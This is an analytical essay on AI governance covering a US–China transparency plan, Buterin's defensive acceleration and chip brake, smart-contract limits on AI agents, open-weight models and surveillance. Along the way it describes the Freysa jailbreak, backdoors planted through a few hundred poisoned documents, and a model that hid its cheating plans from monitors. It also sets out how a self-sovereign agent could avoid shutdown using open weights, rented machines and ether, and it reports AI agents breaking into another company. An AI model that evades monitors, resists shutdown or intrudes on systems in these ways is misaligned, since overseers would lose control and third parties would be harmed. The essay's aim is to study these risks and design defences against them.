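Better public judgement of risk depends heavily on publishing the research. An official deciding whether a new training method is safe currently relies on experts from the company that invented it, because hardly anyone else has seen the evidence. Rival companies could review the evidence in confidence and would have good reason to expose a reckless competitor, but they would all still be biased against rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could look for mistakes in the company's safety case (its argument that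 the model is safe), and courts could more easily judge whether regulators were acting fairly.

Secrecy hampered METR's Frontier Risk Report, according to a METR researcher who ran it. Every question to the companies needed an obvious connection to a risk that METR had already identified, so METR couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers. When a wider group was allowed to, it raised many points that the first group had missed. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints.

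Bringing more people into safety research mainly requires giving them access to the newest models. Most people with the right skills work outside the leading companies and can't study these models. Governments could let vetted researchers run experiments in the data centres without publishing anyone's code, though they would probably admit far fewer people than an open system would.

The incentive to race weakens only if companies can see each other's research. A company looks for better algorithms largely to get ahead of competitors, and it gains much less if they can copy its algorithms at once. The paper's example is "neuralese", AI reasoning in a form that people can't read. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to abandon it before others do. If all research were public, a company that developed neuralese would make its own models harder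 to monitor and would immediately have to share the advantage it gained. If only auditors saw the research, the company could keep the advantage and would have a reason to persuade them that neuralese was harmless.

This argument is good but probably overstated. Critics commenting on the announcement point out that whoever uses a discovery first still benefits, and that publishing can even encourage research, because scientists like credit for their work. Google's DeepMind and the early OpenAI let staff publish partly to attract researchers. A commenter says one of the plan's authors accepted much of this on a podcast, saying that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" must come from regulation.

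Auditors could do most of the enforcement, but publishing the research would make cheating riskier, because a company that has learned how a small, overworked team of auditors operates still can't predict what thousands of outsiders will look for. Publishing only helps if someone checks the material, though. Cloudflare overlooked false certificates for its own service for a year and a half, and the logs of a frontier AI project would be far harder to read than a list of certificates. The plan relies on AI systems to help read them, so outsiders would need to trust those systems too.

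Publishing the research would also help more companies and countries reach the frontier, because they could copy the leaders' algorithms. This could help prevent domination, because if several countries have similar AI, people whose government uses it for propaganda may be able to consult a foreign model. But a company with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals would still have a large advantage, so the benefit also depends on how governments share out computing power.

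The boldest claim is that total research transparency "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties, because the monitors would track and publish every step of training. But a significant part of the training data would stay secret, and Anthropic's research found that a few hundred malicious documents were enough to plant a back door. Such documents could be in the secret part. An AI inside the data centre could search that data and report what it found, but outsiders would then have to trust that this AI had no secret loyalties itself.

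Full publicity would be most useful when official auditors don't want to find anything. In one hypothetical case, American companies train a shared political bias into their models, and the American government, which has the same bias, ignores it. Chinese auditors might notice, but they might also be too busy or not care. An outside researcher who found evidence in the public records could at least alert the public.

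The authors concede that publicity wouldn't stop the two governments from agreeing to keep secrets together. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, goes further, arguing that any group strong enough to carry out Plan A could carry out a slightly different version without the limits on its own power, and would have every reason to. One of the authors replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. That seems right, but it means the plan protects much better against a coup by one company or country than against a joint one.

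Publishing research also offers limited protection against AI that develops dangerous goals by accident, because training records may not reveal those goals. Publication would let more people study the problem, and slower progress would give them more time. Kokotajlo thinks a well-executed Plan A would probably allow researchers to solve it. Overall, though, he expects that they won't solve it in time, partly because the plan is unlikely to happen.

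### Is poor regulation worse than secret projects?

Publishing algorithms would help anyone running a secret AI project. The authors accept this because they are more worried about poor regulation. They also think algorithms are extremely difficult to protect from a determined state, so secrecy would achieve less than people hope.

They don't expect a secret project to get far, mainly because it would have so few chips. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them explains that the scenario gives a hidden Chinese project computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. By the start of 2029, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, and about half are used for AI research, so legal research has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project.

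Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms make chips 100 times (10²) as productive over the course of the deal. If 67% of this progress, measured in factors of ten, leaks under full publicity, the secret project's chips become 10^(2 × 0.67), or about 22 times, as productive. They become about 9 times as productive under filtered transparency and about twice as productive under algorithmic security. Full publicity would therefore make the project roughly two and a half times as powerful as filtered transparency would, and 11 times as powerful as algorithmic security would.

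Legal research would stay far ahead in all three cases. But a secret project would still be dangerous if it could pass the ceiling that everyone else respects.

Leaks would matter less if algorithms improved less. If they improved only tenfold, full publicity would make the project just 1.6 times as powerful as filtered transparency would. This is one reason the authors want AI to improve mainly through more chips, with regulators holding back new algorithms. But this defence against leaks depends on good regulation, and their main worry is that regulation won't be good. If regulators failed to stop a dangerous algorithm, total transparency would give it to everyone. The authors can answer that publicity makes such failures less likely, which is plausible but untested.

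One commenter fears that researchers will discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make sharing it a serious crime, as governments do with nuclear secrets. Another asks how a deal between two governments would survive such a discovery, since both would know the algorithm and could use it secretly. An author adds that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

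The likelihood of such a discovery depends partly on whether new ideas work without many chips. A third commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. This estimate is compatible with Barnett's finding that many recent advances took only a handful of chips to develop, because an idea can need few chips to discover and still be of little use until someone applies it at a large scale.

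In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a copy of part of the same discussion, others object that a new technique might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and that governments can't take back what they have published. One of them concludes it would be better to choose plans that can be changed later.

The events of 2026 support the paper's ranking of the two dangers for now. OpenAI's agents broke into another company after OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs and carried on. No secret state project is known to have caused anything comparable, although people would be much less likely to hear about it. The ranking could change once AI can do most research by itself, because a secret project would then need fewer experts.

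Because publication is irreversible, it seems wiser to start with filtered transparency and widen it as regulators learn which kinds of research are safe to share. But companies would keep much of their incentive to race in the meantime.

### A deal without a dispute procedure

Plan A says much more about how governments would detect dangerous research than about how they would agree to stop it. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American experts want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it's fine. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

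*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results from a pure contest of strength. Plan A has none, and the paper doubts that this is an accident, because any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. If only the two of them voted, every disagreement would end in a tie, and neither would want to let other countries decide.

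An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even a loose arrangement much better than the present situation. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been almost enemies and kept spying on each other, but their officials planned the war together every day. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in similarly constant contact. The comparison is helpful, but those allies were both already fighting Germany, and the United States and China don't yet see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy.

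The lack of a procedure is more worrying because each side could destroy the other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no such signal for dangerous AI, so governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. A government might also use the threat for other purposes. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from a crisis in which both countries lost theirs. The critic argues that leaders would be less likely to sign because they would be accepting a definite new danger in return for protection from an uncertain one.

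Most disagreements would never reach a president. A commenter under the announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new dataset. Academics complain that the company's model has become suspiciously capable, but the American regulator has many other complaints to handle and only 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because of environmental concerns about a data centre. By the time anyone investigates, other companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, since governments are better at controlling physical objects. A co-author thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warns that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a bigger advantage in a world with few other chips.

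*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay its author drafted with the help of AI, finds a similar weakness in the plan's appendix on how it might fail. In the scenarios described there, the monitoring works and the alarm goes off, but regulators defer to companies, or leaders approve a safety case because they want to succeed. Publicity can make it more embarrassing to ignore an alarm, but it can't force anyone to respond.

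### Would either government agree to it?

The scenario assumes that China would want a deal because it is losing the race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and doubts that this would persuade China to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history. China is ahead in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its leaders may be confident of catching up in AI. An author conceded that this would seriously weaken the argument that China would want a deal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want one. In general, the side falling behind has more to gain from a slowdown.

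A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the plan considers the separate interests of the US president, Congress and the AI companies, but mostly treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer could still weaken the leaders who have to approve it. Another commenter replies that those leaders would be in even more danger if they lost the race to superintelligence.

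Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that this would slow China too, since its progress relies largely on American advances. The authors also list smaller steps, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers.

American companies may be a bigger obstacle than China. The authors expect the leading ones to oppose total research transparency because algorithms are their main advantage, and much of the US government to oppose it because a rival would see everything. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that openness would help others go faster. That argument would be much weaker if governments were limiting everyone's speed, but until they do, a company that publishes alone mostly helps its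 competitors.

Publicity could also discourage honest safety research. A company that tests whether its model lies to users may get an embarrassing result, which it couldn't keep quiet under total transparency, so it might prefer tests it expects to pass. The paper acknowledges this danger, which is smaller under filtered transparency because only auditors and other companies would see the results. Letting outsiders rent chips and run the tests themselves should help, as long as they can afford enough chips.

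The METR researcher would love total research transparency but calls it "a very tall order". The US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to reveal extremely valuable secrets, and would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She thinks this could achieve a lot, especially if evaluators work inside the companies, but that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

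## Does decentralised infrastructure restrain powerful AI or help it escape restraint?

Plan A would put two governments in charge of nearly all the world's AI chips. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, distrusts plans that concentrate so much power. He would rather build infrastructure that nobody controls and that helps everyone defend themselves, but an uncontrolled AI could also use it.

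### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin worries that a superintelligent AI might wipe people out or keep them as pets. He also worries that a small elite might use AI to rule a country indefinitely, because robot soldiers don't refuse orders and automated surveillance leaves opponents nowhere to regroup.

Buterin doubts two popular remedies. A single international body that develops the most advanced AI could turn into a world government. In nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI for everyone to a monopoly by any one group, though his respondents are not typical of the public. He also thinks a balance in which many competing AIs keep one another in check would be unstable, based on Ethereum's history. One program used to run more than 70% of Ethereum's network, and it took deliberate effort to bring its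 share below 45%. An AI that improves itself could pull ahead much faster than people could react.

His alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and software with mathematical proofs of security. In *d/acc* (2025), he matches such defences to three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague and persuading people. If all three were much harder, society would depend less on whoever controls the strongest AI.

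The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, long before the defences are ready. He proposes two stopgaps. One is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, giving them a reason to secure it. The other is an emergency brake on industrial AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every chip, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. In a crisis, the brake could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

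Any of the three bodies could trigger a shutdown by refusing to sign. If each had a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if each also had a 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 14% per year.

*reply to vitalik on d acc*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a small advantage in intelligence could bring a very large advantage in attack, so defence might fail at some point during AI's rise. This is less worrying for software with a valid security proof, but human bodies and minds have no such proof.

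### Openness in every layer

Buterin extended the argument in a September 2025 essay, *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. Publishing an app's source code doesn't protect its users if the operating system or the chip underneath can spy on them. He therefore wants outsiders to be able to inspect every layer, especially in health care, finance and voting. Companies and governments would then have fewer back doors for controlling people, and an AI would have fewer flaws to exploit. Open hardware is likely to be slower, so he would start where security matters more than speed. This is sensible, but the data centres that train frontier models would probably come last.

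The *Trustless Manifesto*, which Buterin published with Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner in November 2025, sets a similar standard for blockchains. A system should not depend on secrets that only insiders know, on intermediaries nobody can replace, or on results that outsiders can't check from public data.

Buterin's emergency brake would fail this test, because every AI chip would depend on three irreplaceable bodies. The manifesto is about Ethereum, not AI hardware, so he isn't contradicting himself. But for people to be able to stop an AI, some of them must have a power that the AI can't work around, and that makes them the kind of intermediaries the manifesto rejects.

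### Verdon's case for speed

Guillaume Verdon, who runs the chip company Extropic and is known online as Beff Jezos, represents effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which favours developing technology as fast as possible. He debated Buterin in 2026 on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, which republished the debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to a short summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, both worried about concentrated power, but Verdon thought broad acceleration was the best way to counter monopoly, while Buterin wanted defensive, decentralised infrastructure.

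Verdon's view has some merit. If a company is six months ahead and everyone starts moving twice as fast, its lead shrinks to three months, so it has less time to exploit it. But if its AI speeds up only its own research, the lead grows. Buterin had already argued in *d/acc* that decentralised acceleration without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. His argument seems stronger if AI can do most AI research, because the leader would then gain the most from going faster.

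### An AI agent with an allowance

Suppose an AI agent runs a small online shop. Its owners put 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds assets and pays them out by fixed rules. The agent has a key that lets it spend up to 1 ether a day. Five people hold other keys, and any three together can freeze payments, replace the agent's key or move the money.

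If the agent tries to send 5 ether, every computer that follows Ethereum's rules rejects the payment. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent could spend 1 ether just before and another just after. The keyholders might therefore lose 2 ether before they react, but not 100.

A spending limit in a smart contract is much stronger than an instruction telling the agent not to overspend. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa invited people to pay for a chance to talk it into giving away its funds, which its instructions forbade. After 481 failed attempts, someone convinced it that its function for sending money was for receiving money, and won about $47,000. A limit in the contract would have held, because the contract enforces it regardless of what anyone persuades the agent to do.

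The override is also fairly robust if the keyholders are independent. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that three or more are unreachable is about 0.9%. Likewise, if a hacker has a 10% chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.9%.

But one trick can fool all the keyholders at once. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though several people had to approve transfers from the wallet that held the money. The hackers had tampered with the web page the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while the signers were approving a change that gave the hackers control of the wallet.

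The contract also binds only the assets inside it, as the table shows.

| What the agent does | Does the contract stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| Tries to spend 5 ether in one day | Yes |
| Spends 1 ether a day on something its owners would hate | No. It checks the amount, not the purpose |
| Opens a second wallet and persuades strangers to fund it | No. The limit covers only the first wallet |
| Breaks into another company's computers | No. This needn't involve the ledger at all |
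| Persuades three keyholders to raise its limit | No. Three valid signatures are all it requires |

The owners could restrict payments to approved recipients, but a recipient could pass the money on. None of Buterin's three takeover routes requires using the contract. OpenAI's agents, for instance, didn't need to spend money to get into Hugging Face.

An agent might even earn money by attacking other contracts. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic reported testing AI agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. In simulation, the agents found two new flaws that would have let them take $3,694. Running the GPT-5 agent cost $3,476, so the attacks would barely have made a profit, but better models could make them more profitable.

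### Agents that nobody can switch off

If the owners instead leave out the human override and give up their own keys, Ethereum will protect the agent's control of its money as strictly as it enforced the daily limit. No court or company could force the contract to return the money.

Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that hide where money came from, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Its developers had given up the power to change its main contracts, which kept running after the sanctions. A US appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, partly because nobody can own a contract that nobody can change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

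Validators who refused to process an AI agent's payments would not stop those payments unless nearly all validators took part. Filtering on Ethereum peaked in November 2022, when nearly 80% of new blocks came through services that excluded sanctioned addresses. If 80% of blocks exclude a payment, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. Even if 99% exclude it, the average wait is only 20 minutes. To block it completely, a majority of validators would have to reject other validators' blocks for containing it.

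Money alone doesn't keep an agent running, though. It also needs a model and chips. A company that runs a closed model can cut the agent off, and the owner of the chips can unplug them, even if a secure enclave hides the agent's key from that owner. If the agent holds dollar-linked tokens, the company that issues them can often freeze them. An agent could get around these obstacles by using an open-weight model, renting machines in several countries and holding ether. Each step takes skill and money, but none requires new technology.

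Some developers want self-sovereign agents, which control their own keys and assets with little or no human intervention. Botao Amber Hu, Yuhan Liu and Helena Rong interviewed experts, founders and developers about these agents for *Trustless Autonomy* (2025). Supporters see them as a way to avoid central control by AI companies. *Trustless Autonomy* points out that the infrastructure is meant to remove the need for trust, but the language models it protects still make things up and behave unreliably. Making an agent tamper-proof also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Interviews are good evidence of what developers want and worry about, but they can't show how many agents act alone.

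The best-known examples were less independent than their publicity suggested. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal helped make a joke cryptocurrency popular, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts and controlled its wallet. Its success is better evidence that an AI can attract money by persuasion than that it can keep that money out of human control.

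Standards for agents have advanced further than independent agents have. In August 2025, people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004, a standard titled "Trustless Agents". It describes three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects reviews from its clients, and the third records checks of its work, such as re-execution or attestation. The identity and review registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026, while developers were still discussing the registry for checks.

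The missing registry matters most for safety. According to the standard, registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, and fake agents can inflate a reputation. Someone who registers 1,000 agents can have each one praise the other 999. Promoters' counts of registered agents are therefore weak evidence. An agent that paid its own bills for a year after its makers gave up their keys would be far stronger evidence.

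### Votes for wealth

Ethereum doesn't check whether a person or an AI owns the deposits that give validators their votes. An AI that earned enough money could therefore buy a third of the stake, which is enough to keep blocks from becoming final, or two thirds, which is enough to finalise them alone.

In early 2026 validators had staked about 36 million ether. A newcomer would have to stake another 18 million to hold a third of the new total of 54 million, or another 72 million to hold two thirds. At an illustrative price of $2,000 per ether, these stakes would cost $36 billion and $144 billion, though buying so much would drive up the price. Under its 2025 limits, Ethereum accepted at most 57,600 ether of new stake per day, so building up even a third would take about 312 days. If the newcomer then refused to vote, Ethereum would gradually drain the newcomer's deposits until the other validators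 held two thirds of the stake again. Ethereum has no comparable automatic remedy against someone who holds two thirds.

An AI that could spend $36 billion would already be very powerful, so buying stake is probably not the easiest way to take over the ledger. Hacking or persuading existing stakers could be cheaper. Lido, the largest staking service, has at times coordinated nearly a third of all stake, though many separate companies run its machines.

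Many smaller projects also let token holders vote on how to spend shared funds, but have weaker protections. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction and used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk. The borrower approved a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's reserves, then repaid the loan. The project lost about $180 million.

Giving each person one vote would remove the advantage of wealth, but the system would need a way to verify who is a person. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* describes one solution, a zero-knowledge proof based on a digital passport, which shows that a voter is a unique citizen without revealing which one. This could keep AI systems from voting directly, but it wouldn't stop a rich or persuasive AI from influencing voters.

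### The DAO reversal

People can also override the ledger itself, as they did in 2016 after an attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. The contract paid out withdrawals before updating the investor's balance, so in June an attacker withdrew the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

The fund's own rules locked the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write new software that moved it to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favoured the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether, and Buterin concedes in *My techno-optimism* that a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July. People who objected continued to run the old ledger as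 Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

People who want humans to stay in charge cite this as proof that people can overrule code. Supporters of decentralisation reply that nobody could impose the change, since each user chose which software to run and dissenters could keep the old version. Critics of blockchains see a small group of developers and rich holders rescuing investors from a contract that was supposed to be final. All three descriptions are accurate, because humans did override the code, the vote was unequal, and those who disagreed were free to leave.

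Ethereum's 2016 reversal of the DAO theft is weaker evidence that people could stop a dangerous AI agent. Ethereum's users had weeks to act, knew where the money was and mostly agreed on what to do. They have been less willing to intervene since. When an accident froze about 500,000 ether in contracts made by the company Parity in 2017, the community decided not to release it. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some people called for a similar reversal, but Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's core developers, explained that it was no longer practical. The hackers could move the money at once, and undoing their transfers would have disrupted many unrelated payments. An AI agent that expected a reversal could spread its assets across several blockchains within minutes.

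A brake therefore works much better if people build it in before an emergency. The default when nobody acts also matters. Under Buterin's plan for AI chips, the machines stop unless all three bodies sign, whereas the shop's agent keeps spending unless three keyholders intervene. Owners of a risky agent could copy the safer default by making its key expire every week unless three people renew it.

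### Do open model weights spread power or danger?

Anyone who can withdraw the model an agent runs on can cut the agent off. Developers can't do this with open-weight models once people have downloaded the weights.

Supporters value them for the same reason. If a few companies control all the capable models, they can cut off critics, raise prices or slip hidden instructions into everyone's prompts. With an open-weight model, users can run a copy themselves and researchers can examine its internals. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin asks whether people might accept a ban on extremely advanced AI more readily if governments also required developers to open-source any models that remained legal. The open-source requirement would reduce the profit motive and give more people access.

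Even when a model's weights are open, whoever has the most chips still has the advantage, as with published research. A company that can run a million copies of the model has a much larger workforce than a town library that can run ten. It is also hard to tell from the weights how the developer trained the model, so everyone could end up running copies with the same secret loyalty.

Opponents worry that open-weight models spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its closed model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations. Claude's safeguards didn't prevent this, but Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines,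 its developer would probably never have known.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly. Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) showed that stripping the safety training from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights took about 30 minutes on one GPU. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reports a more durable protection, which is to remove texts about dangerous biology from the training data. Models with 6.9 billion weights trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so the method helps less if an agent can search the internet.

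How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already get elsewhere. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. These copies still did worse than its closed model o3, and in biology they were only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. This is useful evidence that one release was fairly safe, though it came from the company that wanted to release the models. It doesn't show that a series of small steps will stay safe, because each release can make more capable models available, and developers then compare the next release with those.

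In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A delay this short means no company keeps a unique ability for long, but it also gives hospitals, software companies and governments little time to prepare before everyone has that ability, including agents that nobody can switch off. Defensive acceleration could make open weights safer by shortening the time defenders need to prepare. For now, the best compromise seems to be giving defenders a new model first and releasing its weights only once they have fixed the most serious weaknesses it can exploit. If such weaknesses can't be fixed in time, as may be true in biology, the case for withholding the weights is much stronger.

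## Could pervasive transparency itself become a means of domination?

Most of the checks described so far work by keeping records, and some of those records are about ordinary people. If someone asks a chatbot about an illness, a lawsuit or how to organise a protest, an auditor may want the record of that conversation, and so may the secret police. A system built to prevent domination could therefore allow whoever runs it to dominate everyone else.

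### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, without anything forcing him to respect her interests. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives a harsh order. She is still unfree, because her good treatment depends on his goodwill, and she has good reason to flatter him.

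Surveillance can be a means of domination. Suppose an employer can read its staff's private messages but never does. Employees who know this may still avoid complaining about their boss or talking about a union. The historian Quentin Skinner made this point about email in a 2013 interview, arguing that people lose liberty as soon as someone can read their messages, whether or not anyone does.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of this view, argue that power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If they are right, a government's long record of restraint counts strongly in favour of its surveillance system, whereas for Pettit it counts for little unless something would force a worse government to show the same restraint. Stored records are a reason to side with Pettit, because a government elected in 2032 could read conversations from 2028 that people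 thought were safe at the time.

In Pettit's view, a state can exercise power over people, for example by taxing them, without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does. That requires grounds for a challenge, a way to voice it and a forum that has to respond. To prevent domination, transparency therefore has to show what the powerful are doing, leave weaker people enough privacy to organise, and give someone the means to overturn a decision. If a government published every search of its citizens' records but no court could hear a complaint, people would know about the searches but still be dominated, because they couldn't effectively contest them.

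### Brin's two cities and Bostrom's urn

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, opens *The Transparent Society* (1998) with two future cities that both have cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought the cameras would come anyway, so people could choose only who would control them. He compares the second city to a restaurant, where diners rarely stare at strangers because they would be caught. He wants to keep some privacy, especially at home, but thinks the powerful will always find ways to watch everyone else, so everyone else should be able to watch them too.

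The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a different case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an easy way to make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If the urn contains one, civilisation may survive only if states can reliably stop even very small groups from using it. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious scenes to human officers. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant.

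His argument depends on whether such a technology exists. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls the most worrying kind "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks scientists will probably discover one under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. He admits this view rests on intuitions that people with other training, such as many economists, often don't share.

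Even if Bostrom is right about the danger, surveillance may only delay a catastrophe. Suppose a million people could follow such a recipe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 63% a year. Surveillance that stops 99% of attempts lowers the risk of a catastrophe to about 1% a year, but over a century the risk is again about 63%. If the system also had a 1% chance each year of falling into the hands of a permanent tyrant, the chance of that happening within a century would also be about 63%. This favours monitoring the few materials and machines a recipe needs over monitoring everybody forever, while others work on defences.

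*The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the cameras Brin describes to counter the danger Bostrom describes. Biologists could watch one another and notice a colleague who keeps copies of a deadly method or goes to the lab at 3 a.m., even if every government had failed to recognise the threat. A commenter expects such a reform to stop halfway, exposing the lives of ordinary people while those at the top keep their privacy for reasons such as national security. The essay's author replies that society should then undo the reform entirely. But by then, the people who had kept their privacy would be well placed to refuse.

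### When one side has more AI

Brin's argument depends on both sides being able to use what they see. Someone has to analyse the records, and AI makes this much easier for whoever has the most of it. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites recent work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify anonymous people on a large scale from ordinary text. It adds that governments sometimes get around limits on surveillance by buying data from companies.

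Suppose a city publishes daily records about each of its million residents, and one AI chip can analyse 1,000 records a day. The mayor's office has 1,000 chips, so it can analyse everything. A residents' group with ten chips can analyse only 1%, but it mainly wants to watch the city's 5,000 officials, and it can check each of them twice a day. Brin's idea therefore holds up better than one might expect when computing power is very unequal, because there are few powerful people to watch.

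But the mayor can use the same records to find out who runs the group, who employs them and what they would hate their families to know. In 2008 the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Brin that when a police officer demands your identity card, seeing his doesn't make you equals, because he can still arrest you. Brin replied that nobody has ever managed to stop the powerful from watching, so the protection that works is to watch them too.

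Brin's reply is a good one for officials, but the secret ballot is a strong counterexample for everyone else. A landlord who can't find out how his tenants voted can neither buy their votes nor evict them for voting the wrong way. If all votes were public, the tenants could see the landlord's vote too, but that wouldn't help them. It therefore makes sense to demand more openness from people with more power.

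### Does openness make people more honest?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Transparency reduces secrecy, but it may increase deception, because people who know that anyone might read their words become evasive. A head teacher, for example, may write a reference too bland to be useful to an employer. O'Neill also feared that a flood of unsorted information would make it harder for people to decide whom to trust.

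The US central bank provides an unusually good test of how transparency changes behavior. Members of its interest-rate committee generally believed that staff erased the recordings of their meetings. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the bank agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement after the change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat judged the overall effect positive in 2018. They found that inexperienced members also debated less, but came better prepared and cited more data. O'Neill was therefore right about the danger, though the benefits can outweigh it.

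AI models can learn to evade monitoring too. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans.

The best reply to O'Neill is that verifiable transparency makes some kinds of deception harder. A company that has handed over a hash commitment for each test log can't rewrite the logs before an inspection. Its engineers can still write less candid notes, but a delay before publication, like the central bank's five years, may reduce the temptation to do so.

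In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency, including that people can see a system without understanding it, that a company can bury an important fact under unimportant ones, and that exposure achieves little if nobody has the power to respond. They also warn that transparency can hurt vulnerable people.

However, people can govern things they don't fully understand. Regulators approve drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show what the drugs do and regulators can withdraw them. Google didn't need to understand everything that had gone wrong at Symantec to make Chrome stop accepting its certificates. Ananny and Crawford's argument shows that transparency is insufficient on its own, but it doesn't rule out that transparency could work when combined with the authority to act. They want to hold the whole system accountable,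 including the people who run it.

### The surveillance objection to Plan A

Plan A would make AI research public, but not customers' conversations. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says people obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT, and the interview summary says data centres serving customers would remain private.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this promise is very weak. The promise depends on zero data retention, which means that an AI provider stores no record of a user's prompts or the model's replies. According to the paper, the plan sets three worldwide caps, measured in the computing power of NVIDIA's H100 chip.

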